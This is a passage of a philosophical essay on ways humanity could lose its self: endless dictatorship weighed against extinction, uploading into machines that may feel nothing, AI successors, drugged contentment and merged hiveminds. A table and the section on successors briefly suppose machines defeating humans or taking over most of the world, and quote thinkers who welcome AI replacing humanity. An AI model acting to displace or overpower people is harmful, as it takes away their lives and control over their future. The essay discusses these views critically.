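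Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) classifies dystopias from which humanity can't recover according to who wants them, and both routes fit this classification. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites the book along with Caplan's chapter.

| Kind of dystopia | Who wants it | Ord's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undesired | Nobody, but people cannot coordinate to change it | Market competition that drives standards down for everyone; population growth that keeps lowering the quality of life |
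| Enforced | A small group, which imposes it on the rest | A totalitarian world state like the one in *1984* |
| Desired | Most people, who are mistaken about its value | A single fundamentalist religion for ever; a grave injustice that nobody recognises; replacement by machines that cannot feel |

Only an enforced dystopia is a dictatorship in the ordinary sense. In an undesired dystopia, a shopkeeper might make all her own decisions and have neighbours who respect them, but go bankrupt if she raised her prices or shortened her hours. Like people in a disempowered humanity, she may still be a free agent in her own life.

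### How long is too long

How we rank a dictatorship against extinction depends on how likely it is to end. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of falling in each century. The probability that it is still in power after 100 centuries is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and it lasts 1/0.01, or 100, centuries on average. Suppose also that humanity would otherwise survive for 10,000 centuries, that each free century is worth +1 and each unfree century −10, and that extinction now is worth 0. All these values are invented. On average there would be 100 unfree centuries and 9,900 free ones, so the expected total is

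(100 × −10) + (9,900 × 1) = −1,000 + 9,900 = +8,900

This is much better than extinction. If the regime can never fall, the total is 10,000 × −10, or −100,000, which is much worse.

| Chance of falling per century | Average length in centuries | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | +8,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| None | 10,000 | −100,000 |

The middle row shows that a dictatorship can be worse than extinction even if it isn't permanent. With a 0.1 per cent chance of falling in each century, it would almost certainly fall within the 10,000 centuries, but by then too much of the future would have passed under it. With these values, the two outcomes are equally bad when the chance is about 0.11 per cent per century.

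Caplan's thousand-year standard is therefore a poor guide to this question. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each century has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but on these numbers it is still far better than extinction.

Russell's point that we do not know the future also weakens his case here. Suppose we are unsure whether the regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling in each century or no chance at all. If the probability that it can never fall is 10 per cent, the expected total is 0.9 × 8,900 − 0.1 × 100,000, or −1,990. Extinction is the better bet whenever that probability is above about 8 per cent. If unfree centuries are as bad as these numbers assume, someone who prefers survival in the hope that tyranny will end has to be fairly confident that it will.

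The calculation also gives every century equal weight. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that some ethical theories do this, while others discount the future or value only effects on people who already exist. Even a small discount changes the result, because the unfree centuries come first. If each century counts for 0.2 per cent less than the one before, the dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling has an expected total of about −420.

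Even without a discount, adding up centuries does not show who suffers before the recovery. A man who is born and dies in the regime's third century gets nothing from the 9,900 free centuries that follow. If his life was worse than never having lived, other people's happiness makes the total larger but does not compensate him.

The −10 matters most and is the hardest number to defend. Most people under Stalin and Mao tried to stay alive, which suggests they found their lives worth living. The evidence is weak, since people may also try to stay alive out of fear or for their children's sake. Still, a regime that jails a few thousand dissidents a year is very different from the one in Orwell's novel. If an unfree century were worth +0.2, even a permanent dictatorship would total +2,000. That would be a terrible loss compared with the 10,000 points of a free future, but better than extinction.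 So permanence can make a dictatorship rank below extinction only if life under it is worse than no life at all.

### Lost or only suppressed

Under the loss-of-self definition, what matters is whether anyone still has a self, not these totals. People in a world dictatorship still feel, remember and make plans, so nearly all of them have a self in the first two senses, a subject of experience and a person. In those senses, the dictatorship is not absolute evil, however long it lasts. It can be absolute evil only if "self" means a free agent.

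Even then, it is not clear that people have lost the ability to choose. Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who had been a slave, taught that a tyrant can chain a man's leg but not his power of choice. He was right that oppression can leave this power intact, but a man who can choose only his attitude to his chains is missing most of what we mean by freedom. Hook was closer to the ordinary meaning when he described freedom as including the freedom to say "no" to tyranny and the freedom to be different. In *1984*, Winston Smith has very little freedom, but he still starts a secret diary of his own, writing in a corner of his room that the screen on the wall can't see.

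The end of Stalinism is better evidence than a novel, and it shows that the regime had suppressed people's agency without destroying it. When Khrushchev relaxed the censorship, Alexander Solzhenitsyn, a former prisoner in the camps, had something to publish. Gorbachev had spent his whole career in the party and could still decide to change it. If everyone's agency had ended under Stalin, nobody could have done these things when the pressure eased.

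A defender of the definition could say that permanent suppression amounts to loss. If a pianist spends the rest of her life in handcuffs, it makes little practical difference that she could still play without them. But it makes some difference to her, because she knows what she can't do and minds. It also matters to anyone who wants to help her, since they need only find the key, whereas they could do nothing if her hands were gone. The suppression is also permanent because of something outside her. Two women might have the same abilities and be equally oppressed, yet under the definition only one would have lost her self, because the police in her country were too strong ever to be defeated.

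The other half of free agency, recognition by other people, also survives in part. Even if the government treats a man as nobody, his wife may still ask for his advice and his friends may still trust him with secrets. To take away all recognition, the regime would have to make people stop trusting one another. Stalin's police went some way towards this by encouraging people to inform on their neighbours.

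The ruler is a free agent, so he presents the same difficulty as the camp guards. The amended definition would still cover his dictatorship, provided he was never willing to free the others. An undesired dystopia, however, might have no ruler.

After about a century, nobody alive would remember freedom. The regime would have deprived people born under it of a free life, but they could not lose one they had never had. "Loss of self by all of humanity" therefore exactly describes only the first generation, and almost everyone who lived under an endless dictatorship would be born later. They would still be born with the capacity to begin something new, so the regime would have to suppress it in every generation. Caplan imagines a government avoiding this by breeding loyal citizens in test tubes and raising them in state orphanages. If it bred children who could not even form the wish to disobey,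 it would need fewer police and cause less fear. Such a dictatorship might be milder than Stalin's by the usual measures of suffering, even though it would come much closer to ending the self.

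## People turned into beings that feel nothing

Suppose a company can copy a customer's brain into a machine with the same memories, voice and opinions, but the scan destroys the brain. The first customers report that they feel wonderful, so everyone else follows. Ten years later, people still seem to marry, argue about politics and write songs, but the machines feel nothing, even when they complain of a headache.

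Turning people into machines that feel nothing would end the self more thoroughly than a dictatorship that bred obedient citizens. The machines would still store memories and carry out plans, but no subjects of experience would remain, and so no persons or free agents either. For anyone who thinks consciousness matters, this would also be a normative extinction. But could a machine work like a brain without feeling anything?

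### Zombies and working copies

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that is physically identical to a conscious human but has no experiences. It has the same neurons as its human twin and says the same things, including that it is conscious. The company's machines are not zombies in this strict sense, because they have silicon chips instead of neurons.

Someone can therefore believe that zombies are possible and still think the machines would be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the idea of a zombie is not contradictory, but he also thinks that under the actual laws of nature, a good enough copy of a brain would be conscious. Ned Block, another philosopher, rejects zombies but ties consciousness to biology.

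Chalmers counts a copy as good enough if it has the same functional organisation. A description of this organisation lists the brain's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on signals from outside, but not what the parts are made of. Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, provided that the description is detailed enough to capture everything the systems are disposed to do.

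Block objected that the population of China could in principle organise itself to do what a brain's neurons do, and that it would be bizarre if this produced a group mind. John Searle made a similar point about water pipes. Chalmers replied that it is just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce a mind, yet they do. The strangeness of a material is therefore only weak evidence that it can't produce a mind.

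### One neuron at a time

Chalmers tries to do better with an argument about "fading qualia", where qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. He assumes the view he wants to refute and shows where it leads.

1. Chalmers is watching a noisy basketball game. A silicon machine called Robot has the same functional organisation as he does, but feels nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn Chalmers into a copy of Robot gradually. They replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did, then replace its neighbour, and continue until no neurons remain. His functional organisation stays the same throughout, and so does his behaviour.
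3. His experience is vivid at the start and absent at the end, so it must either stop suddenly or fade.
4. If it stops suddenly, replacing a single neuron switches off all the noise and colour, and putting the neuron back switches them on again. Chalmers finds this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it fades, there is someone halfway, called Joe, who sees pale pink when he says he sees bright red, and hears a distant rumble when he complains about the noise. Joe is rational and attentive, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and can never find out. Chalmers finds this very unlikely too.
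6. So experience probably doesn't disappear at all, and Robot is probably conscious.

Chalmers does not claim that this is a proof. He admits that experience often fades, for instance when we fall asleep, but then our abilities fade with it. Some blind people insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

Searle suggested that the patient might realise he was going blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could produce this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before and the chips do the work of the missing ones. If Chalmers is right, and if silicon really can't feel, gradual conversion would take away a person's ability to feel without ever alarming him.

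The weakest step is the claim that Joe could not be so wrong. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, discusses a related case in which someone flips a switch between a neural circuit and a silicon one. An apple looks red, then blue, then red again, and the viewer never notices. Chalmers considers this absurd, but Schwitzgebel argues that introspection could easily miss a real change in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain were exactly the same.

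Mogensen (2025) discusses a similar objection from Block in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Block argues that something is wrong with Joe, because his introspection is misfiring. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by assuming that health depends on functional organisation, which is close to what Chalmers is trying to prove. Mogensen finds the objection understandable but suspects that someone could repair Chalmers's argument, because something about Joe is plainly bizarre.

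### When there may be no answer

In Mogensen's own reply, Joe makes no mistake. Suppose that a conscious experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity, just as water has to be H₂O and not some other clear, drinkable liquid. As the surgeons replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it still counts as brain activity.

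Something similar happens if the owner of a wooden ship replaces its planks with steel ones. No single plank turns it into a steel ship, and halfway through there may be no right answer about which kind of ship it is, but it never becomes a fainter kind of wooden ship. In the same way, Mogensen suggests, it may be neither true nor false that Joe sees bright red, while it is definitely false that he sees pale pink. On this view, Joe definitely has no experience by the end, but no single neuron's replacement ends it, and he never has a dim experience to be wrong about.

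This reply relies on two disputed assumptions, that consciousness has vague boundaries and that it depends on the brain as a whole. If each region produced its own part of an experience, replacing the visual regions might remove the colours and leave the noise, and Joe would again be mistaken about what he experiences. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, whose account of brain-wide activity Mogensen uses, sees no reason why a simulated brain would not be conscious. Vagueness is also harder to accept about pain than about ships, because we expect there to be a fact about whether Joe's headache hurts. But Mogensen does show that someone who ties consciousness to biology can answer Chalmers without believing that Joe's experience vanishes suddenly or that Joe is deluded about it.

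In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about whether even the finished machine feels anything. He adapts an argument from the philosopher David Papineau, which assumes that everything is physical. When a man with a sore knee thinks "that's horrible", his brain is in a biological state and is also carrying out an abstract pattern of information processing. The two always occur together in him, and he can't tell from the pain which of them he means by "that". A silicon copy would have only the pattern, so there may be no answer to whether it has the horrible thing he was thinking of.

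If so, there may be no answer to whether the company killed all its customers, and the loss-of-self definition would be indeterminate in the case where the stakes are highest. A definition that counted only the survival of *Homo sapiens* would avoid this problem, but it would count the copying as absolute evil even if every copy were conscious and happy.

Evidence from existing AI systems doesn't resolve the dispute. Mogensen mentions work by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, which found that Anthropic's Claude models could do something that looks like introspection, but very unreliably. As he recalls, the newest model in the study did best. He also sees a reason to doubt that language models have emotions, since on William James's theory an emotion is an experience of changes in one's own body, and most of them have no body to monitor.

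Such evidence helps show how closely the workings of an AI system resemble those of a human mind. But a biological theorist would still deny that the company's machines felt anything, even though they would introspect as well as we do and some could have bodies. A 2023 expert report that Mogensen quotes concludes that conscious AI systems could realistically be built soon *if* consciousness requires only the right causal relations between inputs, internal states and outputs. The first customers' enthusiasm would also be no evidence that the copying had worked, because they would report feeling wonderful whether or not it had.

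### An empty planet and an unfeeling one

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland with no children. *Superintelligence 18*, which summarises the relevant part of the book, explains that competition might bring this about if unconscious minds earned their wages more efficiently than conscious ones. They could then replace the conscious minds even if nobody wanted this. In Ord's example of replacement by unfeeling machines, by contrast, people would want it to happen.

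*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) discusses another of Bostrom's scenarios, in which people learn to hand over all their thinking to external programs that are not conscious. These people would at first keep their living bodies and might still feel hunger or cold, so they could lose much of what makes them persons before they stopped having experiences. They would feel nothing only if the programs took over sensation as well.

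If only experience has value, a society that feels nothing is worth no more than an empty planet, even if its members write songs and fill the galaxy. On that assumption, someone who takes a further-loss view because future people would have been happy should regret extinction and the loss of feeling equally, while someone who cares only about preventing suffering should welcome them equally.

This comparison leaves out everyone except humans and machines. An Earth empty of humans would still have animals, and in tens of millions of years it might have another intelligent species. A machine civilisation that covered the land with factories could prevent both. The unfeeling society is therefore worse than the empty Earth if those future lives would have been good, and better if they would have been mostly miserable.

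Unfeeling digital minds would not always cost humans their lives or their selves. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| What happens | Human subjects left | Loss of self by all of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| The machines do the unpleasant work and humans live well | Many | No |
| The machines defeat humans in a conflict over land or resources | None | Yes |
| Everyone chooses to be copied | None | Yes |
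| The machines take over most of the world and a small human population remains, in luxury or in service | Few | No |

On the total view, the last outcome might be nearly as bad as the two above it, because nearly all the happy people who could have lived never will. On the loss-of-self definition, it is quite different from those two, because the few people who remain still have their selves. That definition also doesn't distinguish the conflict, which is a massacre, from the copying, which looks like a popular consumer product.

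### Does it matter how it happens?

Nobody would mourn the people who disappeared. If a man went to the company on Monday and his daughter followed on Friday, she would spend the week talking to a machine that she took for her father. Being deceived would spare her the grief and fear of a recognisable extinction. This is a real advantage, but it would do her father no good. Her mistake would also harm her, because she would not have gone to the company herself if she had known he was dead.

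The customers would have agreed to be scanned but not to die, just as a patient who consents to an operation to cure him hasn't consented to one that kills him. A company that knew its customers would die would be guilty of murdering everyone. If it sincerely believed, as they did, that they would survive, perhaps nobody would be guilty of more than carelessness, but a woman scanned at thirty would still lose her remaining fifty years. People who decided to have no children would keep those years and would know what they were choosing.

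Some people might knowingly accept the risk. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that copies are conscious, and set aside whether a conscious copy would be the same person. A dying man might reasonably choose to be copied. But if everyone is copied, there is a 90 per cent chance that everybody survives and a 10 per cent chance that nobody does, because silicon either can support experience or can't. If all 8 billion people instead had an operation with a 10 per cent death rate, about 7.2 billion would survive. The expected number of survivors is the same in both cases, but only the copying puts all of humanity at risk at once. Anyone who takes a further-loss view therefore has a strong reason to want some people to stay as they are.

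Culture would appear to continue, since the machines would still prove theorems and perform Bach, while extinction would end both. Mogensen notes that some theories of welfare count knowledge of important truths as good for whoever has it, and that it may be possible to know things without being conscious. Many people say, for example, that a corporation knows how many products it makes. If this is knowledge in the relevant sense, conversion would save part of what extinction destroys. It would save less of the value of music, because a cello suite is largely meant to be heard, and the machines would only process the sound.

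The process might also be reversible. Since the machines behave as we would, some of them would work on the philosophy of consciousness, and one might convince the others that silicon can't feel. They might then use the original scans to grow living brains again. They would resist the conclusion, because each would tend to insist that its own experiences were vivid. But people can accept an unwelcome conclusion when an argument leads there, and machines that reason as we do could too. Extinction without successors would leave nothing that could try to reverse it.

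This might not bring back the same people. On Locke's view, a woman who woke with the original customer's consciousness and memories would be the customer, so conversion would be much less bad than extinction if anyone ever reversed it. Others would say that the customer died in the scanner and that the woman who woke was a new person who resembled her. Conversion would then be a massacre, and reversing it would only create new people.

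Gradual conversion by surgery would be easier to undo. The patients would keep their bodies and could have children, who would be born with ordinary brains and would feel things unless surgeons replaced their neurons too. When surgeons had converted everyone alive, no human subjects would be left, but *Homo sapiens* would arguably not be extinct. So every self, even in the thinnest sense, could be lost without extinction.

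### Autonomy without feeling

The argument so far rests on the assumption that an unfeeling machine has no moral importance of its own. Mogensen (2025) challenges part of this assumption in *Once More, Without Feeling*, arguing that a being can matter morally for two separate reasons. It may have welfare, so that its life can go well or badly for it, or it may be autonomous, meaning roughly that it governs itself by rational reflection.

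Mogensen asks us to imagine Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She thinks about what she has reason to do, judges fairly reliably what is valuable, and knows enough about the world to act on her judgments, and no manipulator has implanted her values. None of this requires her to have emotions, moods, pleasures or pains. Mogensen thinks that nothing can be good or bad for someone who lacks all of these, because she would feel nothing about anything that happened to her. So Artemis could be autonomous without having any welfare.

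We already respect autonomy in ways that don't depend on welfare. In the interview, Mogensen imagines a friend who secretly breaks into his accounts and invests his money so well that Mogensen ends up richer. The friend has still wronged him. Chalmers's more extreme example is "Vulcans", who are conscious and have intellectual and moral goals but never feel emotion, pleasure or pain. Most people would think it monstrous to kill a large number of Vulcans to give a hamster a treat. Mogensen agrees, and thinks the Vulcans' autonomy best explains why.

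But Vulcans are conscious, unlike the company's machines. Mogensen leaves open whether autonomy can exist without consciousness, or would matter if it did. On one side, the abilities he ascribes to Artemis do not obviously require experience. MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* summarises a related argument by the philosopher Jen Semler that a being without consciousness could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. It may also look like prejudice to respect one being's decisions and ignore another's only because the second feels nothing.

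Mogensen, on the other hand, is inclined to think that autonomy requires consciousness, because it requires rational beliefs. If he sees a garden covered in snow, the experience of seeing it helps justify his belief that it has snowed. Some patients with brain damage have blindsight, which means that they can often guess correctly what is in front of them without any experience of seeing it. Their guesses are reliable, but the patients do not seem justified in believing them. A machine without experience would be in a similar position with all of its beliefs. One could object that a belief is justified as long as the process that produced it is reliable enough.

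If the autonomy of beings that feel nothing does matter, conversion might be less bad than extinction, because billions of beings whose choices deserved respect would remain. But this assumes that a world with such machines is better than a world without them, which doesn't follow even if it would be wrong to interfere with a machine that already exists. Similarly, we have to keep the promises we make, but we have no duty to make as many as possible. The machines' autonomy also wouldn't benefit the people whose brains the company destroyed.

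The machines might still have some welfare. A driver whose steering fails at 60 miles an hour may concentrate so hard on stopping the car that he notices only afterwards that he has been screaming. Mogensen thinks the driver may have been afraid without consciously feeling fear, although he is far from sure. If emotions can be unconscious, and can also occur in a being that is never conscious, the machines could have desires, and it would be bad for them if those desires were frustrated. He finds it intuitive that such interests would count for much less than ours.

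### Successors

Copying everyone converts people who already exist, whereas in replacement new beings take over as the old ones die out, and the new beings have lost nothing. If unfeeling robots inherited the Earth after the last humans had died peacefully of old age, nobody would have lost their self any earlier than usual, but everyone would have if the robots had killed them first. The robots and their civilisation could be exactly alike in both cases.

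Unfeeling successors might also create large numbers of beings with good lives, as Greaves suggests. Her suggestion follows from her view that what matters impartially is that many beings fare well throughout the long future. If the company's copies did the same, the future might regain all its value, but the beings they created would be new individuals, and the original customers would still be dead.

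Some people would welcome AI successors. Torres attacks them in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, which quotes Google co-founder Larry Page as calling digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Roboticist Hans Moravec wrote cheerfully in 1989 that the human race was in its last century, and computer scientist Richard Sutton has said we should not resist succession to AI. Philosopher Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that we should engineer our own extinction if artificial creatures could use the planet's resources to have better lives.

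These people's arguments support different futures. Shiller's argument depends on our successors having better lives than ours, so it doesn't support replacing us with machines whose lives have no value for them. Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement for faster AI development called effective accelerationism, says he wants to preserve "the light of consciousness", though not necessarily in human form. If silicon can't support experience, his project would end the consciousness he wants to preserve. An argument from cosmic evolution doesn't rule out a world without experience, because a natural or even inevitable process could lead to one.

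Torres objects that the accelerationist view is compatible with replacing people against their will, perhaps violently. This objection is powerful, and it applies even if the successors would be conscious and happy, since killing someone to make room for a happier person is still murder. Torres also repeats the complaint that transhumanists claim to oppose extinction while accepting the end of *Homo sapiens*. That is a good reason to specify which kind of extinction one means, but not to think that our species matters more than a conscious successor would.

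Torres predicts that posthumans would probably eliminate us, because they would have no reason to keep an inferior species. This is less convincing. Adults don't usually get rid of their parents when they become stronger and cleverer than them. But that is because they tend to love them, so whether posthumans would eliminate us depends on what they care about.

*Response to nostalgebraist*, an online essay about a future run by AI, argues mainly that a future without anything like friendship, compassion or connection would be bad, however well the AI systems cooperated. Companies cooperate without caring about one another's profits because they have contracts and auditors. Some very capable people feel no compassion, so intelligence doesn't guarantee it. The essay treats compassion and similar qualities as necessary but not sufficient for a good future, and presents this as a moral claim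 that nobody can prove.

On this view, consciousness would not be enough to make a successor worth having. AI systems that felt satisfaction when they met their production targets, and cared about nothing and nobody else, would be conscious and might even have positive welfare on some theories. Many of us would still be sorry if a civilisation of them were all that came after us. The economist Robin Hanson warns against making such judgments hastily, and compares people who reject a future of brain emulations to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values. He has a point about successors whose lives seem strange to us but worthwhile to them, but his comparison doesn't apply to the company's machines, because they don't find anything worthwhile.

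## People who still feel but are no longer separate persons

Consciousness could outlast separate persons in at least two ways. A drug in the water supply that took away everyone's ability to remember and plan would leave 8 billion contented subjects of experience but no persons. If everyone's minds merged instead, the resulting single mind might remember and plan brilliantly, but no separate persons would remain. Both worlds would still contain pleasure, unlike a planet of unfeeling machines. How much better that makes them depends partly on whether pleasure is all that matters.

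### Contentment without persons

The best-known picture of a contented humanity is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). Its World State grows embryos in bottles, teaches children slogans in their sleep and gives adults soma, a drug that cheers them up without a hangover. But most of the characters are still persons. Bernard Marx resents his colleagues and wants to impress them, and his friend Helmholtz wants to write something better than slogans. Soma only interrupts their capacities, as sleep does. The character closest to a non-person is a lift operator from the lowest caste. The state stunts the brains of that caste by depriving its embryos of oxygen. When the operator reaches the roof, the sunlight fills him with rapture, until a voice from a loudspeaker orders him back down.

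The drug in the water would go further. A teacher with debts and a difficult class might drink it on Tuesday night. On Wednesday she enjoys her toast, the birdsong and a warm bath that the machines have run for her. She will never be lonely or anxious again. Her pupils drank the water too, so they don't miss her. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life good for the person living it, so they should say that she has done very well.

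An opponent will say that the teacher hasn't done well, because she no longer exists. On Locke's view, she ended when her memories and plans did, and a different creature now lives in her body. Its pleasure doesn't make up for her loss, any more than the pleasure of a dog living in her house would. A hedonist may reply that pleasure is good whoever has it. But that would also justify killing the teacher and using her salary to keep several happy dogs, which most people would consider a reason to reject the view.

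The teacher may not have gone, though. If she learned on Tuesday that the creature in her body would have an agonising illness on Friday, she would probably be afraid for herself, and knowing that she would have forgotten everything by then would hardly comfort her. Bernard Williams used a similar example against theories that base identity on memory. If she is right to fear the pain as her own, the creature's pleasure is hers too, and the same subject of experience has survived although she is no longer a person.

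She has still lost a great deal. She wanted to get her class through its exams and to see Lisbon, and the bath is no substitute for either. The loss remains even though, as the hedonist can point out, she no longer wants these things. The scientist in McGinn's example could say the same about the rival whose intelligence he lowered, and it would not excuse him.

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) argues that feelings aren't everything. He imagines a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and while you are in the tank you think they are real. Nozick expects you to refuse, because you want to do things and not just feel as if you had done them. You also want to be a certain kind of person, and Nozick calls someone who has spent years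 in the tank "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. His third reason is that the machine confines you to a reality that people have made. The philosopher Roger Crisp, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), sums up his view of the good life as being in contact with reality.

Nozick calls plugging into the experience machine "a kind of suicide", which is too strong for the version he first described. The man in the tank remembers a life, even if much of it never happened, and every two years he comes out to choose his next experiences. The machine deceives him, but he is still a person. In 1989 Nozick added that someone who stayed on the machine for life would probably make no choices. That person would lose their self in the fullest sense, as a free agent, but not obviously in the other two senses.

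*Analyzing Nozick's reasons against living in an Experience Machine* rejects all three reasons but admits that a dread of plugging in remains. Some of this dread may be reluctance to leave the life we know. A woman who learned that she had been in a tank since birth might not want to come out if it meant never seeing her children again.

Even if Nozick is right, his example does not show that a contented world is among the worst outcomes. He asks whether life in the machine would be the best possible life, and explicitly sets aside whether it would be better than a dire alternative such as a life of torture. A future can fall far short of the best and still be much better than extinction.

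Crisp's own example is more awkward for hedonists. A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who died at 77, or that of an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure but lives as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's pleasure averages a thousand times the intensity of the oyster's, the oyster's total pleasure overtakes his after 77,000 years. A hedonist who simply multiplies intensity by duration has to recommend the oyster. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such conclusions by ranking some kinds of pleasure above others, and thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Nozick objects that nobody has drawn this distinction adequately, and that it leaves open whether enough of a lower pleasure could outweigh a higher one. A drugged humanity that lasted a billion years would raise the same question.

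C. S. Lewis thought that people could be perfectly happy and no longer human. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argues that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, and of earlier generations over later ones. One generation could, for example, use contraception for selective breeding and so decide what the next would be like. If a generation completely mastered breeding, education and psychology, a few of its members, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, could choose what everyone after them would value. Earlier teachers had passed on a morality that they also had to obey. The Conditioners would be deciding which conscience to manufacture, so their own could not guide them, leaving them only their impulses. Lewis concludes that neither the Conditioners nor their subjects would still be human, and he calls the subjects artefacts.

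This does not follow from conditioning alone. Parents also choose which values to instil, sometimes for their own convenience, and their children grow up to argue with them. A conditioned woman who remembered her childhood, planned her week and began to doubt her teachers would be a person, and to some extent a free agent. She would stop being a person only if the conditioning removed her ability to question it. The Conditioners would be persons too, because someone who acts on impulse can still remember the past and plan years ahead. They raise the same problem for the definition as the guards in the worldwide camp.

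But Lewis helps explain what is wrong with a contented world once everyone who remembers anything else is dead. People born into it would have lost nothing they ever had. If they were able to complain, they could still object that somebody had decided before their birth what they would be capable of wanting, and had not done it for their sake.

In a milder danger, everyone remains a person, but AI systems become better than people at everything worth doing. People might then be safe and comfortable but see no point in their lives. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this "ikigai risk", from the Japanese word for a life's purpose, and credit the idea to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such a loss of purpose isn't inevitable, since people still enjoy chess although computers have long been better at it.

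### When families say that someone has gone

A drugged population is hypothetical, but many families live with someone whose mind is failing, and some say that the person they knew has gone. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people from online support groups who were relatives or friends of patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy, honesty and self-control, while Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement, so it served as a comparison. About three-quarters of the participants described a spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

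Participants answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed to be the same person, and one about daily life. The table gives their average answers.

| Question | ALS (58 patients) | Alzheimer's (114) | Frontotemporal dementia (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
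| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = deep) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient seem like a stranger? (1 = never, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How much has the illness impaired daily life? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed least like themselves, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally.

To find out which symptoms were responsible, the researchers also asked how much each patient had changed in 15 traits closely related to morality, such as honesty and compassion, and in 15 others, such as humour and creativity. Moral change predicted the loss of perceived identity far better than any other symptom did. In their statistical model, patients who differed by one standard deviation in moral change differed on average by 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity, if their other symptoms were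 equal. The corresponding figure for trouble with language was 0.15. Memory loss and changes in the other traits had no measurable effect.

The finding about memory is less certain than the one about morality. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, memory loss had an estimated effect of 0.28, which was not statistically significant. There were only 114 patients, so memory may still matter somewhat.

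The families and Locke may be talking about different things, even though they seem to disagree. A woman can say that her husband is no longer the man she married without believing that anyone has died. The survey questions don't clearly separate being very different from being someone else. A man who has become cruel and dishonest may still remember his wedding and plan a holiday, which makes him a person in Locke's sense. Even for frontotemporal dementia, the average answer about "the same person underneath" was almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

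The judgments may also reflect how the families felt. Participants whose relationship with the patient had deteriorated more tended to see a greater change in identity. Strohminger and Nichols argue that the change in identity harms the relationship, because the statistical links were weaker when they tested the opposite direction. But participants answered all the questions in one survey, so we can't tell which change came first.

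Relying on such judgments to decide whether humanity had lost its self would give strange results. The teacher and her neighbours might still be gentle, so a visitor who had known them could find them much the same. If another drug destroyed everyone's kindness but left their memories and plans intact, the visitor might say that nobody was themselves any more, even though they were all still persons. The study is good evidence that many people care about something in a self that Locke's definition omits. But to find out whether a patient still has memories, plans and reasons, we would have to test the patient instead of asking his wife.

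### One mind instead of billions

When minds merge, a person's capacities may survive or even grow, but people stop being separate. Danaher and Petersen think this could be a good thing (*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, 2020). They ask us to imagine visitors like the Borg, a collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets, except that these visitors let each of us choose whether to join.

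Minds can merge in two ways, both by degrees. They have rational unity if they share beliefs, desires and intentions, as a couple can for long periods. They have phenomenological unity if they share experiences, so that a grandmother might watch a baby's first steps through its father's eyes. In a broad hivemind, people remain distinct but together form a further agent that matters morally. In a narrow one, they have dissolved into the larger agent, have no moral value of their own and can't become separate again. Only a narrow hivemind would end everyone's self, though Danaher and Petersen see no sharp line between the two kinds.

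They don't claim we could build one now. As a reason to take the idea seriously, they cite the philosopher Paul Churchland, who compares a link between two people's brains to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of one brain. The halves learn to communicate so well that we normally think of them as one mind, and brains in different heads might learn to do the same.

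Their first argument is only for keeping an open mind. A white European man in the late 1700s would probably have approved of slavery, so we may be badly wrong about something too, perhaps about the importance of individuals. This is a reason to listen, but it applies equally to every unfamiliar proposal, including terrible ones, so the case for merging has to depend on what we would gain from it.

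Danaher and Petersen suggest four benefits of merging into a single mind: greater intimacy, better problem-solving, impartiality, and a more meaningful and perhaps longer life. Better problem-solving is the most plausible. They note that a modern scientific paper may have so many contributors that nobody understands all of it. But the contributors produce such papers while remaining separate people, and it isn't clear how much more they would achieve as a single mind.

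The argument from intimacy is weaker. Lovers want someone else to know them, and if they became one mind, there would be no one else to do so. Danaher and Petersen anticipate this objection and answer that intimacy is about removing the barriers between people, and that nothing in its logic requires us to stop before the barriers are gone. But wanting to be closer to someone doesn't imply wanting to merge with them.

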